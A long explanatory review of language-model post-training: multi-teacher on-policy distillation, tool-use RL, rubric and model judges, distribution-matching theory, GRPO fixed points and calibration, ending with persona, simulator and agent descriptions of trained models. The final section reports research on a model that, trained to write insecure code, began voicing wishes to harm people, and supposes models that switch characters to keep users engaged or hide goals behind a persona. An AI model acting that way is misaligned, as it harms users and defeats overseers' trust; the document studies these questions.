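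Xiaomi adds an advantage based on the final result, multiplied by a constant, so the student also learns from verifiers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with twelve teachers and no other reward. This version compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of only for the token the student wrote. Since each prompt goes to one teacher, adding teachers does not increase the computation per response, but the developer has to keep all of them available.

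### Why not fine-tune on the teachers' answers?

A developer could also have the teachers write responses and use them for supervised fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into smaller models. This minimises the forward KL from teacher to student. The table compares the fine-tuned toy model with an invented teacher:

| Response to "What is 17 × 24?" | Student | Teacher | log (teacher / student) |
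|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, with working | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 |
| B: right, bare | 0.15 | 0.04 | −1.32 |
| C: wrong, with working | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| D: wrong, bare | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
| E: another question | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |

Of 100 responses from the teacher, about 90 would be A and 3 would be C. Fine-tuning makes all of these responses more likely, including the three with the slip. It makes the student's own mistakes rarer only because the probabilities must sum to one. Of 100 responses from the student, about 60 would be C or D, and on-policy distillation would directly make each of them less likely. It would also make B less likely, even though B is correct, because the teacher seldom answers without showing its working. With enough data and a student able to match the teacher, both methods end at the teacher's distribution.

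The difference grows with the length of the response. Suppose that the teacher makes a mistake in 1% of its traces and corrects 80% of its mistakes, while the student makes a mistake in 20% of its traces and corrects 10%. Then 1,000 teacher traces contain only 10 mistakes from which the student could learn to recover, while 1,000 student traces contain 200. If the student learned to correct 80% of its mistakes, the share of its traces with an uncorrected mistake would fall from 18% to 4%, even if it made mistakes as often as before.

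### How much of the teachers' skill survives

For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi compared the student's results before and after distillation with those of the best teacher for each test. On some tests, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 (trained by RL) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 (trained by RL) | 83.2 |
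| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 67.8 | 74.2 (trained by RL) | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 (trained by SFT) | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The table shows that the student did not fully match its teachers, although the report's abstract says it can "perfectly master" their expertise. On BrowseComp, the student closed only about a third of the gap. In creative writing, where it only had to maintain its score, it lost almost four points, so improving some skills still weakened another.

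The weak result on BrowseComp fits a later finding. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter student recovered the skill of a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning but had particular trouble with two teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning. A likely reason is that those two had moved far from the starting point they shared with the student. Such a teacher may favor tokens that the student almost never writes, so the student's samples give it little chance to learn them. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures this gap by the overlap between the two models' lists of most likely next tokens, and notes that a student learns less easily from a teacher when the overlap is low.

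The evidence that MOPD beats the alternatives is mixed. *MOPD* (2026) used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to compare the method with mixed reinforcement learning, training on one domain after another, fine-tuning on teachers' outputs and merging weights. MOPD scored 5.5 points higher than the next best method on a normalised scale and closed 91% to 95% of the gap to the teacher in every domain. But *P²-MOPD* (2026) found that the plain method recovered less than half of the gain in its worst domain. The paper's own version, which also learns how much of each specialist's weights to mix in, recovered nearly 90%.

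Merging also does better in some tests than the June comparison suggests. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a merge of five specialists in text and images closed 67% of the gap to the teachers before any distillation. The paper also cites a study in which fine-tuning on teachers' outputs matched MOPD when it was tuned well. Part of MOPD's reported lead may therefore come from how carefully the researchers tuned each method. In several of these papers, researchers now merge the weights before distilling, so the student starts closer to all of its teachers.

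### The recipes compared

Lambert and Timbers trace MOPD from Xiaomi's model in January 2026 to DeepSeek V4 in April and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. The table follows their account:

| Model | Training of separate skills | How the developer combines them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | Six specialists | SFT on their outputs, then one mixed GRPO run |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | About six teachers | MOPD |
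| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | More than ten experts | MOPD |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | More than ten teachers | Two rounds of MOPD, the second with refreshed teachers |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Three specialist RL runs | SFT on their traces, then a final RL run |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | RL on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general tasks | One model throughout, with distillation across stages |
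| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | None | Joint RL on text and images, covering code, reasoning and agent tasks |

DeepSeek shows the trend most clearly. It fine-tuned V3.2 on specialists' outputs, then switched to on-policy distillation for V4 within five months. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 stays closer to R1, as both recipes fine-tune a model on traces from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

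The categories overlap. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5 among the models that use MOPD, perhaps because checkpoints from its earlier training stages can act as teachers for the final stage. It also lists Kimi K3, so Moonshot appears to have adopted the method after K2.5. These reports can't show which recipe is best, because the models also differ in size, data and computation.

### Reinforcement learning with tools

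An agent works in a loop. It writes an action, such as a search query or a command, a program carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next action. If aᵢ is the i-th action, oᵢ the result and hᵢ everything before the action, the probability of a whole episode is

Πᵢ π(aᵢ | hᵢ) · P(oᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ)

The second factor comes from the environment and does not depend on the model's weights, so it drops out of the policy gradient. Developers can therefore use the same algorithms as before if they update only on the tokens that the model wrote. However, the formula for the best policy does not apply unchanged, because it assumes that the model can shift probability freely between texts, as it can in a single response. The model cannot make a website load more often or a search engine return a better page for the same query.

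The hard part is building the environments. Xiaomi used about 320,000 tasks for MiMo-V2-Flash:

| Kind of agent | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90,000 | Real | Real |
| Code | 30,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| Search | 150,000 | Real | Synthetic |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

Many of the code tasks came from problems users reported on GitHub. The model could run commands, edit files and declare that it had finished, and unit tests determined the reward. An automatic system rebuilt the right software environment for a project in 70% of attempts, across eight programming languages. More than 10,000 of these environments could run at once. To create hard search questions with known answers, the developers started from a known fact, linked it to others in a chain, and then hid some of the details.

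Web pages needed a different check, since a page can run without errors and still look wrong. Xiaomi recorded a video of each page in use and gave it to a model, which scored the page's appearance and function. Xiaomi found that the model made fewer mistakes with video than with still images.

### Rubrics and model judges

That score comes from a learned model, so it is no longer a verifiable reward in the strict sense. Many of the rewards in current recipes lie somewhere between RLHF and RLVR:

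| Type of reward | Where the standard comes from | What scores the response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Human comparisons | A network trained on them |
| Open-ended judge | Instructions in the judge's prompt | A language model |
| Rubric | A written list of criteria | Usually a language model |
| Judge with a reference | A known good answer | A language model |
| Verifier | A known answer or a set of tests | A program |

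A rubric splits a vague standard into specific criteria. A rubric for an explanation of opportunity cost might have three: the response defines it as the value of the best alternative forgone, gives an example, and stays under 150 words. If the criteria have equal weight, a response that meets two of them scores 0.67. A program can count the words, but a language model has to judge the definition and the example. Xiaomi used detailed rubrics and reference answers in this way for helpfulness and safety. Even for mathematics and code, it combined programs with a model judge.

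About a fifth of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning prompts were general chat, one of four domains. Qwen3 32B scored these responses from 0 to 1, using a reference answer where one existed. The same run covered all four domains, so the algorithm treated Qwen3's score for a chat reply the same way as a program's check of a sum.

Models are now also trained to write reasoning traces for tasks where a program cannot check the answer. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), Bhaskar, Ye and Chen trained models to write a trace before ordinary chat replies and scored the replies with a preference-based reward model. These models did better on chat tests than models trained by ordinary RLHF.

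A model judge can still be over-optimised, like any other learned reward. Ettinger and colleagues say that leaving out the KL penalty did not cause over-optimisation in Olmo 3. Yet the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 78.6 to 69.1 during reinforcement learning, even though training rewarded good chat replies on a fifth of the prompts. AlpacaEval also uses a model judge, so the replies may have got worse, or the two judges may just prefer different things. Human ratings could show which explanation is right.

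### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The comparison leaves out the most widely used reasoning models. The only recipe from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that Lambert and Timbers include is InstructGPT's, from 2022. All three companies publish long documents about their newer models, but these mostly cover test results and safety. Their descriptions of training name broad sources of data and methods such as reinforcement learning, but omit the token counts, data mixtures, rewards and scores after each stage that Ettinger and colleagues give.

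OpenAI's limited disclosure is typical. It announced o1 without describing the training method. It also claimed that changes in grading improved GPT-6 Astra's alignment, but outsiders cannot test this without knowing what the graders rewarded before and after the change.

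## Mathematical accounts of the whole pipeline, and where they stop

Secrecy is only part of the problem. The developers of Olmo 3 published the data, code and checkpoints from every stage, but nobody can write down the distribution the finished model should have and use it to derive the model's behaviour. This is possible for pre-training alone, because a perfectly trained model would match the distribution of its corpus. Several papers have looked for similar descriptions of the later stages.

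The broadest attempt to join them, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), describes each kind of training by a target distribution and the KL divergence between target and model that training reduces.

### Each stage as a target and a divergence

| Training method | Target distribution | Divergence | Target stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
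| Pre-training | The corpus | Forward KL | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The example responses | Forward KL | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses | The teacher | Forward KL | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher | Reverse KL | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 | The current model's own right responses | Forward KL, approximately | No |
| MaxRL, a variant of reinforcement learning | The current model's own right responses | Forward KL | No |

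RLHF is not on this list, but its KL-penalised optimum would fit as another fixed target. The policy approaches that optimum by reducing a reverse KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no obvious target, because its objective is just an average reward. To find one, Huang, Yan and colleagues look for the best single update to a model π that may not move too far. For one prompt, they choose the distribution q that maximises the average reward under q minus β KL(π ‖ q). The solution is

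q\*(y) = β π(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with the same reward get the same multiplier. For the SFT version of the toy model of "What is 17 × 24?", with β = 0.5, λ is about 1.24. The update multiplies the probability of each right response by 2.11 and that of each wrong one by 0.40. A rises from 0.20 to 0.42 and B from 0.15 to 0.32, so A is still a third more likely than B. An ideal update makes the model right more often and leaves the mix of right responses alone.

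This suggests using the model's own correct responses as the target distribution π⁺, which is the distribution STaR's filter keeps. The forward KL from π⁺ to π is −log ρ, where ρ is the probability of a correct answer. Minimising its average over questions therefore maximises the average of log ρ, which is MaxRL's objective, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of ρ.

On any single question, the two objectives push the model in the same direction, but they weight questions differently. Raising a success rate from 90% to 91% adds about 0.01 to both ρ and log ρ. Raising it from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to ρ but 0.69 to log ρ. So ordinary reinforcement learning fits the table well on questions the model nearly always solves and badly on hard ones.

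Graded rewards are harder to fit into this framework. Huang, Yan and colleagues rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each as the probability of accepting the response. The target then depends on the limits used for rescaling. In the RLHF example, B's reward of 0.3 becomes an acceptance rate of 65% if the scale runs from −1 to 1, and 82.5% if it runs from −3 to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not have this ambiguity, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. Huang, Yan and colleagues leave a detailed study of graded rewards to later work.

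### One target, two ways of reaching it

The framework is most useful when two methods have the same target. Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses and on-policy distillation both train a model to match the teacher's distribution, so any difference in their results must come from how they move the model toward it.

When the student already matches the teacher, fine-tuning still changes the weights at random, because any batch of the teacher's responses contains some too often and others too rarely. On-policy distillation leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies each update by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is zero for every response. But if the models differ so much that the student often generates responses that have almost no probability under the teacher, these logarithms become very large in magnitude. Huang, Yan and colleagues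 prove that the noise in on-policy distillation can then exceed that of fine-tuning by any factor.

They tested this on three sets of mathematics problems. The "near" teachers were copies of the student after some GRPO training, and the other teacher was a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over the three sets:

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | After fine-tuning | After on-policy distillation |
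|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Near, 50 steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Near, 200 steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Separate model | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Separate model | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

Each result comes from a single random seed, so gaps of about a point mean little. The collapse in the last row is far too large to dismiss as variation between seeds, and it fits the trouble other researchers have had with teachers very different from the student.

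The framework does not explain why students in the rows with near teachers ended up better than their teachers, since a student that matched its teacher's distribution exactly would get the same score. The theory covers responses to the training prompts, and Huang, Yan and colleagues name generalisation to other prompts as its most important omission.

### Why entropy falls

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's responses less varied, as measured by a fall in entropy. A common explanation is that the model samples its likely responses most often, so training reinforces them most often. Huang, Yan and colleagues argue that random noise in the updates is a separate cause.

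They start with a simpler procedure, iterative self-distillation. The model writes responses, trains on all of them whether right or wrong, and repeats. This amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response. The average update is zero because the model is learning from its own distribution. But each batch is a little unrepresentative, and the updated model writes the next batch, so nothing returns the model to where it began.

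If two responses each have a probability of 0.5 and a noisy step changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673, whichever response gained. When each is equally likely to gain, their average probabilities stay at 0.5, so the noise lowers entropy without favouring either response on average.

The theorem states that a step does not raise the expected entropy, provided that entropy is a concave function of the weights (one that curves downwards) along every update that might occur. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, but training changes the weights. Suppose a single weight θ gives the first of two responses the probability σ(θ). Entropy is then concave in θ only while the more likely response has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, small steps in θ that average to zero raise the expected entropy. Huang, Yan and colleagues assume the condition without proving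 that real networks meet it, so their claim of a steady long-run decline in entropy rests on experiments.

In the most surprising experiment, every response received a reward of −1. Under the same condition as before, the theorem still predicts that entropy will fall, because the average update is still zero and the noise remains. If entropy fell only because training reinforces likely responses, penalizing them should raise it instead.

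For example, let σ(θ) be 0.7 and the learning rate 1. In 70% of steps, the model samples the likely response and lowers its probability to 0.63, which raises entropy from 0.61 to 0.66. In the other 30%, it samples the unlikely response and lowers its probability, which raises the likely response's probability to 0.82 and reduces entropy to 0.46. The average entropy after one step is 0.60, slightly lower than before, even though most steps raise it.

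Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained this way on GSM8K, behaved similarly. Individual steps tended to raise entropy, but occasional steep drops outweighed these increases. The run used one random seed and plain gradient descent, which is simpler than the optimisers developers normally use for large models.

This gives a second reason for subtracting a baseline from the reward, as PPO and GRPO do. A baseline reduces noise, and in further runs with real rewards it also slowed the fall in entropy. Runs with and without the baseline eventually reached similar training rewards.

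### Entropy among the right responses

Some of the fall in entropy is harmless. With a reward of 0 or 1, a model's entropy splits into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ) H(π⁻)

Here h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, and H(π⁺) and H(π⁻) are the entropies among right and among wrong responses. Wrong responses are typically more varied, so a model that becomes more accurate loses entropy even if its right responses stay equally varied. Ideal training that removed every wrong response would lower the toy SFT model's entropy from 1.48 to 0.68 without changing the relative odds of A and B. A drop in total entropy is therefore weak evidence of lost coverage, and the entropy among right responses would be better evidence.

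Huang, Yan and colleagues turned this into a new penalty, conditional KL, which applies only to changes in the mix of correct responses. An ordinary KL penalty also restrains the success rate, which developers want to change. Conditional KL compares each correct response's log-ratio between the current model and the reference model with the average for the correct responses in its group. A response whose probability has grown by a larger factor than average loses some of its reward.

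They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH problems with each penalty. Conditional KL with a coefficient of 1 kept correct responses about as varied as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3 did, and reached higher accuracy. Models trained without any penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on a much harder set.

The method's penalty has no effect unless a group contains at least two correct responses. The published settings include four samples per question. At that size, if the model solves a question a quarter of the time, 74% of groups contain fewer than two correct responses. The penalty is therefore weakest on hard questions, where losing a rare approach matters most.

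### Many optima, and the order of stages

Without a KL penalty, any policy that never gives a wrong answer gets the highest possible reward. In the toy model, this includes every mixture of A and B. The divergence from the target, −log ρ, is also zero for all of them. A model could lose B completely and still match its target perfectly, because the target would have lost B too.

The result then depends on where training starts. Carried to its limit, ideal verifier training removes C, D and E and keeps the ratio of A to B:

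| Starting model | A | B | Right answers at the start | A : B at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.20 | 0.15 | 35% | 57 : 43 |
| After RLHF with β = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 49% | 84 : 16 |

The questions, the verifier and the final score of 100% are the same in both rows. The difference comes from a reward model that gave higher scores to answers with working. Its effect persists in a stage whose reward does not depend on working.

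Swapping these two stages would not change the result in the ideal case, because both only multiply probabilities, and multiplication can be done in any order. Verifier training first gives a 57:43 split between A and B. RLHF with β = 0.5, penalised for distance from that model, then multiplies A by 7.39 and B by 1.82, which again gives 84:16. Supervised fine-tuning, however, has a fixed target. If it came last and ran to its optimum, the model would return to the SFT probabilities, with 35% right answers, whatever it had learned before. In practice, fine-tuning stops well before it erases everything, so the outcome also depends on how long each stage runs.

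The 57 : 43 ratio assumes the ideal update. Ordinary gradient ascent gives a different ratio, even without sampling noise. Suppose each toy response has one adjustable number, a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The gradient for a right response is then its probability times 1 − ρ. A starts with the higher probability, so its logit increases more at every step. Starting from the SFT model, the ratio of A to B reaches about 81 : 19 when the model is right 94% of the time, and 94 : 6 when it is right 99% of the time. Noise may make the loss of variety worse, but in this example the gradient alone causes it. In a real network, responses also share weights, so the ratio could move either way.

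### Where GRPO settles

Practical algorithms depart from the stated objective in further ways. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation and estimates its KL penalty from samples, and both choices affect where training ends. Two papers from early 2025 worked out GRPO's fixed points, the policies that further updates leave unchanged, without accounting for clipping.

The surprise is in the penalty. GRPO's estimate has the right average value, which is the reverse KL from policy to reference. Training follows the gradient of the estimate, however, and Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that at a fixed point this gradient belongs to the forward KL from the reference to the policy. (They use the names the other way round.) For very large groups, the fixed points satisfy

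π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − x), with x = (r(y) − average reward) / (β × standard deviation)

RLHF multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward. The multiplier here is 1/(1 − x), the same kind of expression as in the ideal update of Huang, Yan and colleagues, who also use a forward KL.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keeps the exact reverse KL and isolates the effect of the standard deviation. He supposes that each round of GRPO finds the best policy for advantages computed from the previous round. If the previous policy succeeded with probability p, the next succeeds with probability

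1 / (1 + [(1 − p_ref) / p_ref] · exp(−1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε))))

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. He proves that every fixed point lies above p_ref. The table compares the two analyses with the plain objective, in which the reward is not divided by anything:

| Reference success rate | β | Plain objective | GRPO, Vojnovic and Yun | GRPO, Mroueh |
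|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.87 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.80 | above 0.999 |

When nearly all responses have the same reward, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the reward count for much more than the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that with large groups the final success rate is at least 1/(1 + β²) for any reference rate above zero, however small. At β = 0.04, then the default in a widely used training library, this lower bound is 99.8%. The same value of β therefore restrains GRPO far less than it restrains the plain objective. They also show that subtracting the mean without dividing, and reweighting the penalty by the ratio of new to old probabilities, undoes both departures and restores an optimum of the RLHF kind.

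These formulas take the exact success rate as given. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate it from a small group of answers, and at a success rate of 0.001 nearly every group has no right answer to learn from.

There can also be more than one fixed point. In Mroueh's formula with p_ref = 0.20 and β = 2, a policy that starts at the reference settles at a success rate of 0.41, while one that starts at 0.995 moves to nearly 1. Both cases use the same objective, reference and penalty, so when the reward depends on the current policy, the result can depend on the starting point even with a KL penalty.

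Mroueh checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with β = 0.1. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some questions quickly reached 100%, others oscillated, and those the model never solved at the start hardly moved, all of which the formula allows. But at this β, the formula predicts a success rate above 99% for any question that the reference model solves even once in a million attempts, so its fixed points describe the direction of training much better than the final success rate. The run made a single pass through the training questions and was tested on different ones.

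### What learning theory proves about single stages

Learning theorists study how much data or sampling a method needs before it is guaranteed to work. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) applies this analysis to models that learn from their own judgement of their responses, without outside feedback. Such training cannot create information that the model lacks, but it might still help if the model recognises good responses more easily than it produces them.

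They define sharpening as moving a model towards the responses that the model itself scores highest. This definition doesn't involve correctness, unlike the use of the term in the dispute over RLVR. The simplest score is the log-probability of the whole response. It is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest score is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Training does part of that search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

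One method samples several responses per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes on it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this works if the base model has enough coverage, meaning it already assigns enough probability to good responses. In their basic setting, no method needs substantially fewer samples in the worst case, although a version that varies the number of samples per prompt can do better.

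The other method uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. When the reward is the base model's log-probability, the optimal policy is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Karan and Du sampled from this same distribution without training, with α equal to 1 + 1/β. Reinforcement learning can provably succeed without good coverage if it deliberately explores unusual responses, but standard GRPO only samples from the current policy.

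These theorems guarantee that a method reaches its goal, but not that the goal is a good one. Perfect sharpening of the toy base model, for example, would produce another quiz question every time. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, however, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, so likely responses do tend to be better.

Similarly, the theorems on what written steps add to a transformer do not prove that pre-training on web text, followed by rewards for final answers, would produce suitable weights.

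Several assumptions that are reasonable within one stage fail when stages follow each other:

- The sharpening theory starts from a fixed base model with a certain coverage. Each earlier stage changes the coverage, and reinforcement learning often reduces it.
- Proofs usually assume that training finds the best model in some class. Developers stop early, often because they run out of computation.
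- Formulas for the best policy treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them.
- The theory treats the prompts as draws from one distribution, whereas each stage uses its own.

Applying a theory without these assumptions to a commercial model would still require details of its training that the largest developers do not publish.

### Text, answers and events

Even with complete information, it may be unclear what a model's probabilities ought to be. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers confuse three tasks that call for different outputs. In their example, a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about its tosses say "heads" in 75% of cases because they find it the more natural word.

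| Task | Ideal output |
|---|---|
| Estimate the text | "Heads" with probability 0.75 |
| Predict the next toss | "Heads" every time |
| Estimate the probability of the event | The statement "60%" |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time. A model that guesses heads with probability 0.75 is right 55% of the time, and one that guesses heads with probability 0.60, matching the coin exactly, is right only 52% of the time. A model that samples from the exact probabilities, whether of a coin or of text, is therefore right less often than one that always gives the most likely answer.

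Pre-training is an estimation task. Rewarding right answers changes the task to prediction, though the KL penalty keeps the model somewhere between the two. Wagner and Abend point out that the target can change even when the loss function stays the same. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises cross-entropy, but its examples come from people who were trying to give the best answer. If all of them would answer "heads", a model that estimates their text perfectly will answer "heads" every time.

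Neither task yields the probability of the event, except in special cases. A model's text probabilities match real-world probabilities only if the texts report what happened faithfully and completely, and people rarely write that way. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Their remedy is to have the model write the probability as part of its answer, which they call second-order prediction, so that the most accurate answer is also the honest one. For example, a developer could set the reward to minus the squared difference between the model's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For this coin, the average reward is highest when the model states 0.60.

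On this view, the overconfidence of post-trained models is not a calibration defect, because a good predictor should put all its probability on its best guess. The earlier example of yes-or-no questions supports this as far as the reward goes. But in practice, estimating text and judging what is true are less separate than in the coin example. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' answer frequencies usually matched their accuracy on short questions. That could happen if most of the relevant text contains right answers, which would make estimating the text nearly the same as estimating the truth.

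Stated probabilities can also be badly wrong, as o1's were on Humanity's Last Exam. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but cite evidence that they do better than token probabilities. They argue that more training can correct stated probabilities without changing what the training aims at, whereas correcting token probabilities would mean changing the data or the loss.

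The same weights can be used for all three tasks. Wagner and Abend compare a model that continues the words "The keys to the cabinet" with one that is asked which word is most likely to come next. If "are" follows these words 80% of the time in the corpus, the ideal probability of "are" is 0.8 in the first case and 1 in the second. Defining a target distribution for the whole model would require deciding which task every possible prompt sets.

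## Predictor, simulator or agent: how to describe the trained model

Since nobody can write down a target distribution for a finished model, researchers also use looser descriptions to predict what it will do. A base model is a text predictor. After post-training, the same network might be a text predictor that consistently plays one character, a system shaped mainly by rewards, or a mixture of the two. All three descriptions imply that the model will answer 408 when asked for 17 × 24, because a competent assistant would give that answer and it also earns the reward. They imply different behavior in situations unlike those in training.

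### A simulator that has settled on one character

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous janus, compares a base model to an engine that can run many characters without being any of them. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), extends this idea to assistants such as Claude. To predict how a story or a forum argument continues, a network needs some model of the people in it, so pre-training teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

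This account predicts that when training rewards a response to a prompt, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that response, in all contexts. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that users had asked for, and the model went on to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. On this account, the request matters because it makes writing flawed code a case of following instructions rather than a possible sign of malice.

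A stricter version treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking, and the finished model as predicting text given that evidence. This resembles the Bayesian reading of RLHF, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water, and had the model write the result. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the one that led to the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across variants, the base model typically gave each result a probability near 50%. A pure predictor of the user's words would not favour the puzzle, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's replies. Yet when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data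 file, much as a base model would.

Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. On what they call the operating-system view, the network has no goals of its own, and any goals belong to the character. On the opposite view, often drawn as a masked monster called a shoggoth, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest, and so pursue engagement even though none of its characters has that goal.

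When a model with advanced mathematical skills states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limited ability to play its character. That explanation is plausible, but it means that errors no human would make are rarely evidence against the persona account.

### A system shaped by rewards

Other writers on AI safety argue that it has become misleading to call frontier models text predictors with some post-training, and would instead call them reinforcement-learning systems that started from a text predictor. On this view, pre-training supplies the concepts, without which a program trying random actions in a complex setting would almost never earn a reward. Rewards then determine how the model uses those concepts. The model's skill at mathematics and code could therefore exceed that of the best human authors, and in an unfamiliar situation it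 should rely on strategies that earned rewards, whether or not any human character would use them.

The amount of feedback in a training stage is a poor measure of its influence on the model. Pre-training gives a separate loss for each of trillions of tokens, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero received about 5.3 million scores during reinforcement learning. Those scores were still enough to raise its accuracy on AIME 2024 about fivefold.

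*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, an online essay, suggests that the right description depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. A little may only make some personas more prominent, but a lot can produce reasoning traces that people can't read, and selection among human-like characters would not explain such traces. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account predicts readable traces. The account predicts them if the network treats the trace as the Assistant's own thinking, but not if the trace is just a computation that helps produce the Assistant's reply.

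### A mixture of simulator and agent

In this debate, an agent is a system that chooses actions for their consequences. Some writers think current models combine an agent with a simulator, and attribute this to the delay between action and feedback. In pre-training, the program scores each prediction immediately, and the prediction has no effect on the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, the first command in a long coding task may affect everything after it, and the reward comes only at the end. The longer and less certain the path from action to reward, the more a model gains from planning, keeping track of its situation and influencing its surroundings.

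These writers expect a system dominated by the simulator to absorb a broad approximation of human values from its training text, and one dominated by the agent to pursue narrower goals and push them further. They also guess, with no experiment to support it, that the early layers of the network produce the simulation and the later layers contain the agent that uses it.

| Description | Prediction for an unfamiliar situation |
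|---|---|
| Text predictor | The model does worse when the right answer is improbable text |
| Selected persona | It acts as its trained character plausibly would |
| System shaped by rewards | It uses strategies that earned rewards, even if no human character would |
| Mixture | It interprets the situation with concepts from text and acts more like an agent the more it has trained on delayed rewards |

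### Embers of autoregression

The prediction about improbable text is the easiest to test. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that we can understand a system by asking what problem it developed to solve. Biologists do this when they explain back pain by pointing out that humans walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Language models developed to predict internet text one token at a time (autoregression). They should therefore do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

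One such task is a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message is. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site as likely messages. They then replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, which gave grammatical but odd sentences, and shuffled the words of these to get very unlikely ones. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the sentence:

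| Task | Likely answer | Very unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for turning Celsius into Fahrenheit, 33% of the time. When the numbers in the formula were changed to 7/5 and 31, it never got the right answer. It correctly sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time but into reverse order only 32% of the time, and alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in a large sample of web text. By contrast, ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 was correct 82% of the time for ascending order and 80% for descending.

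The errors themselves fit the explanation. The researchers encoded sentences with one word changed, such as a bridge "of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded it as "own". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the expected word more often than the correct one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) · P(output)

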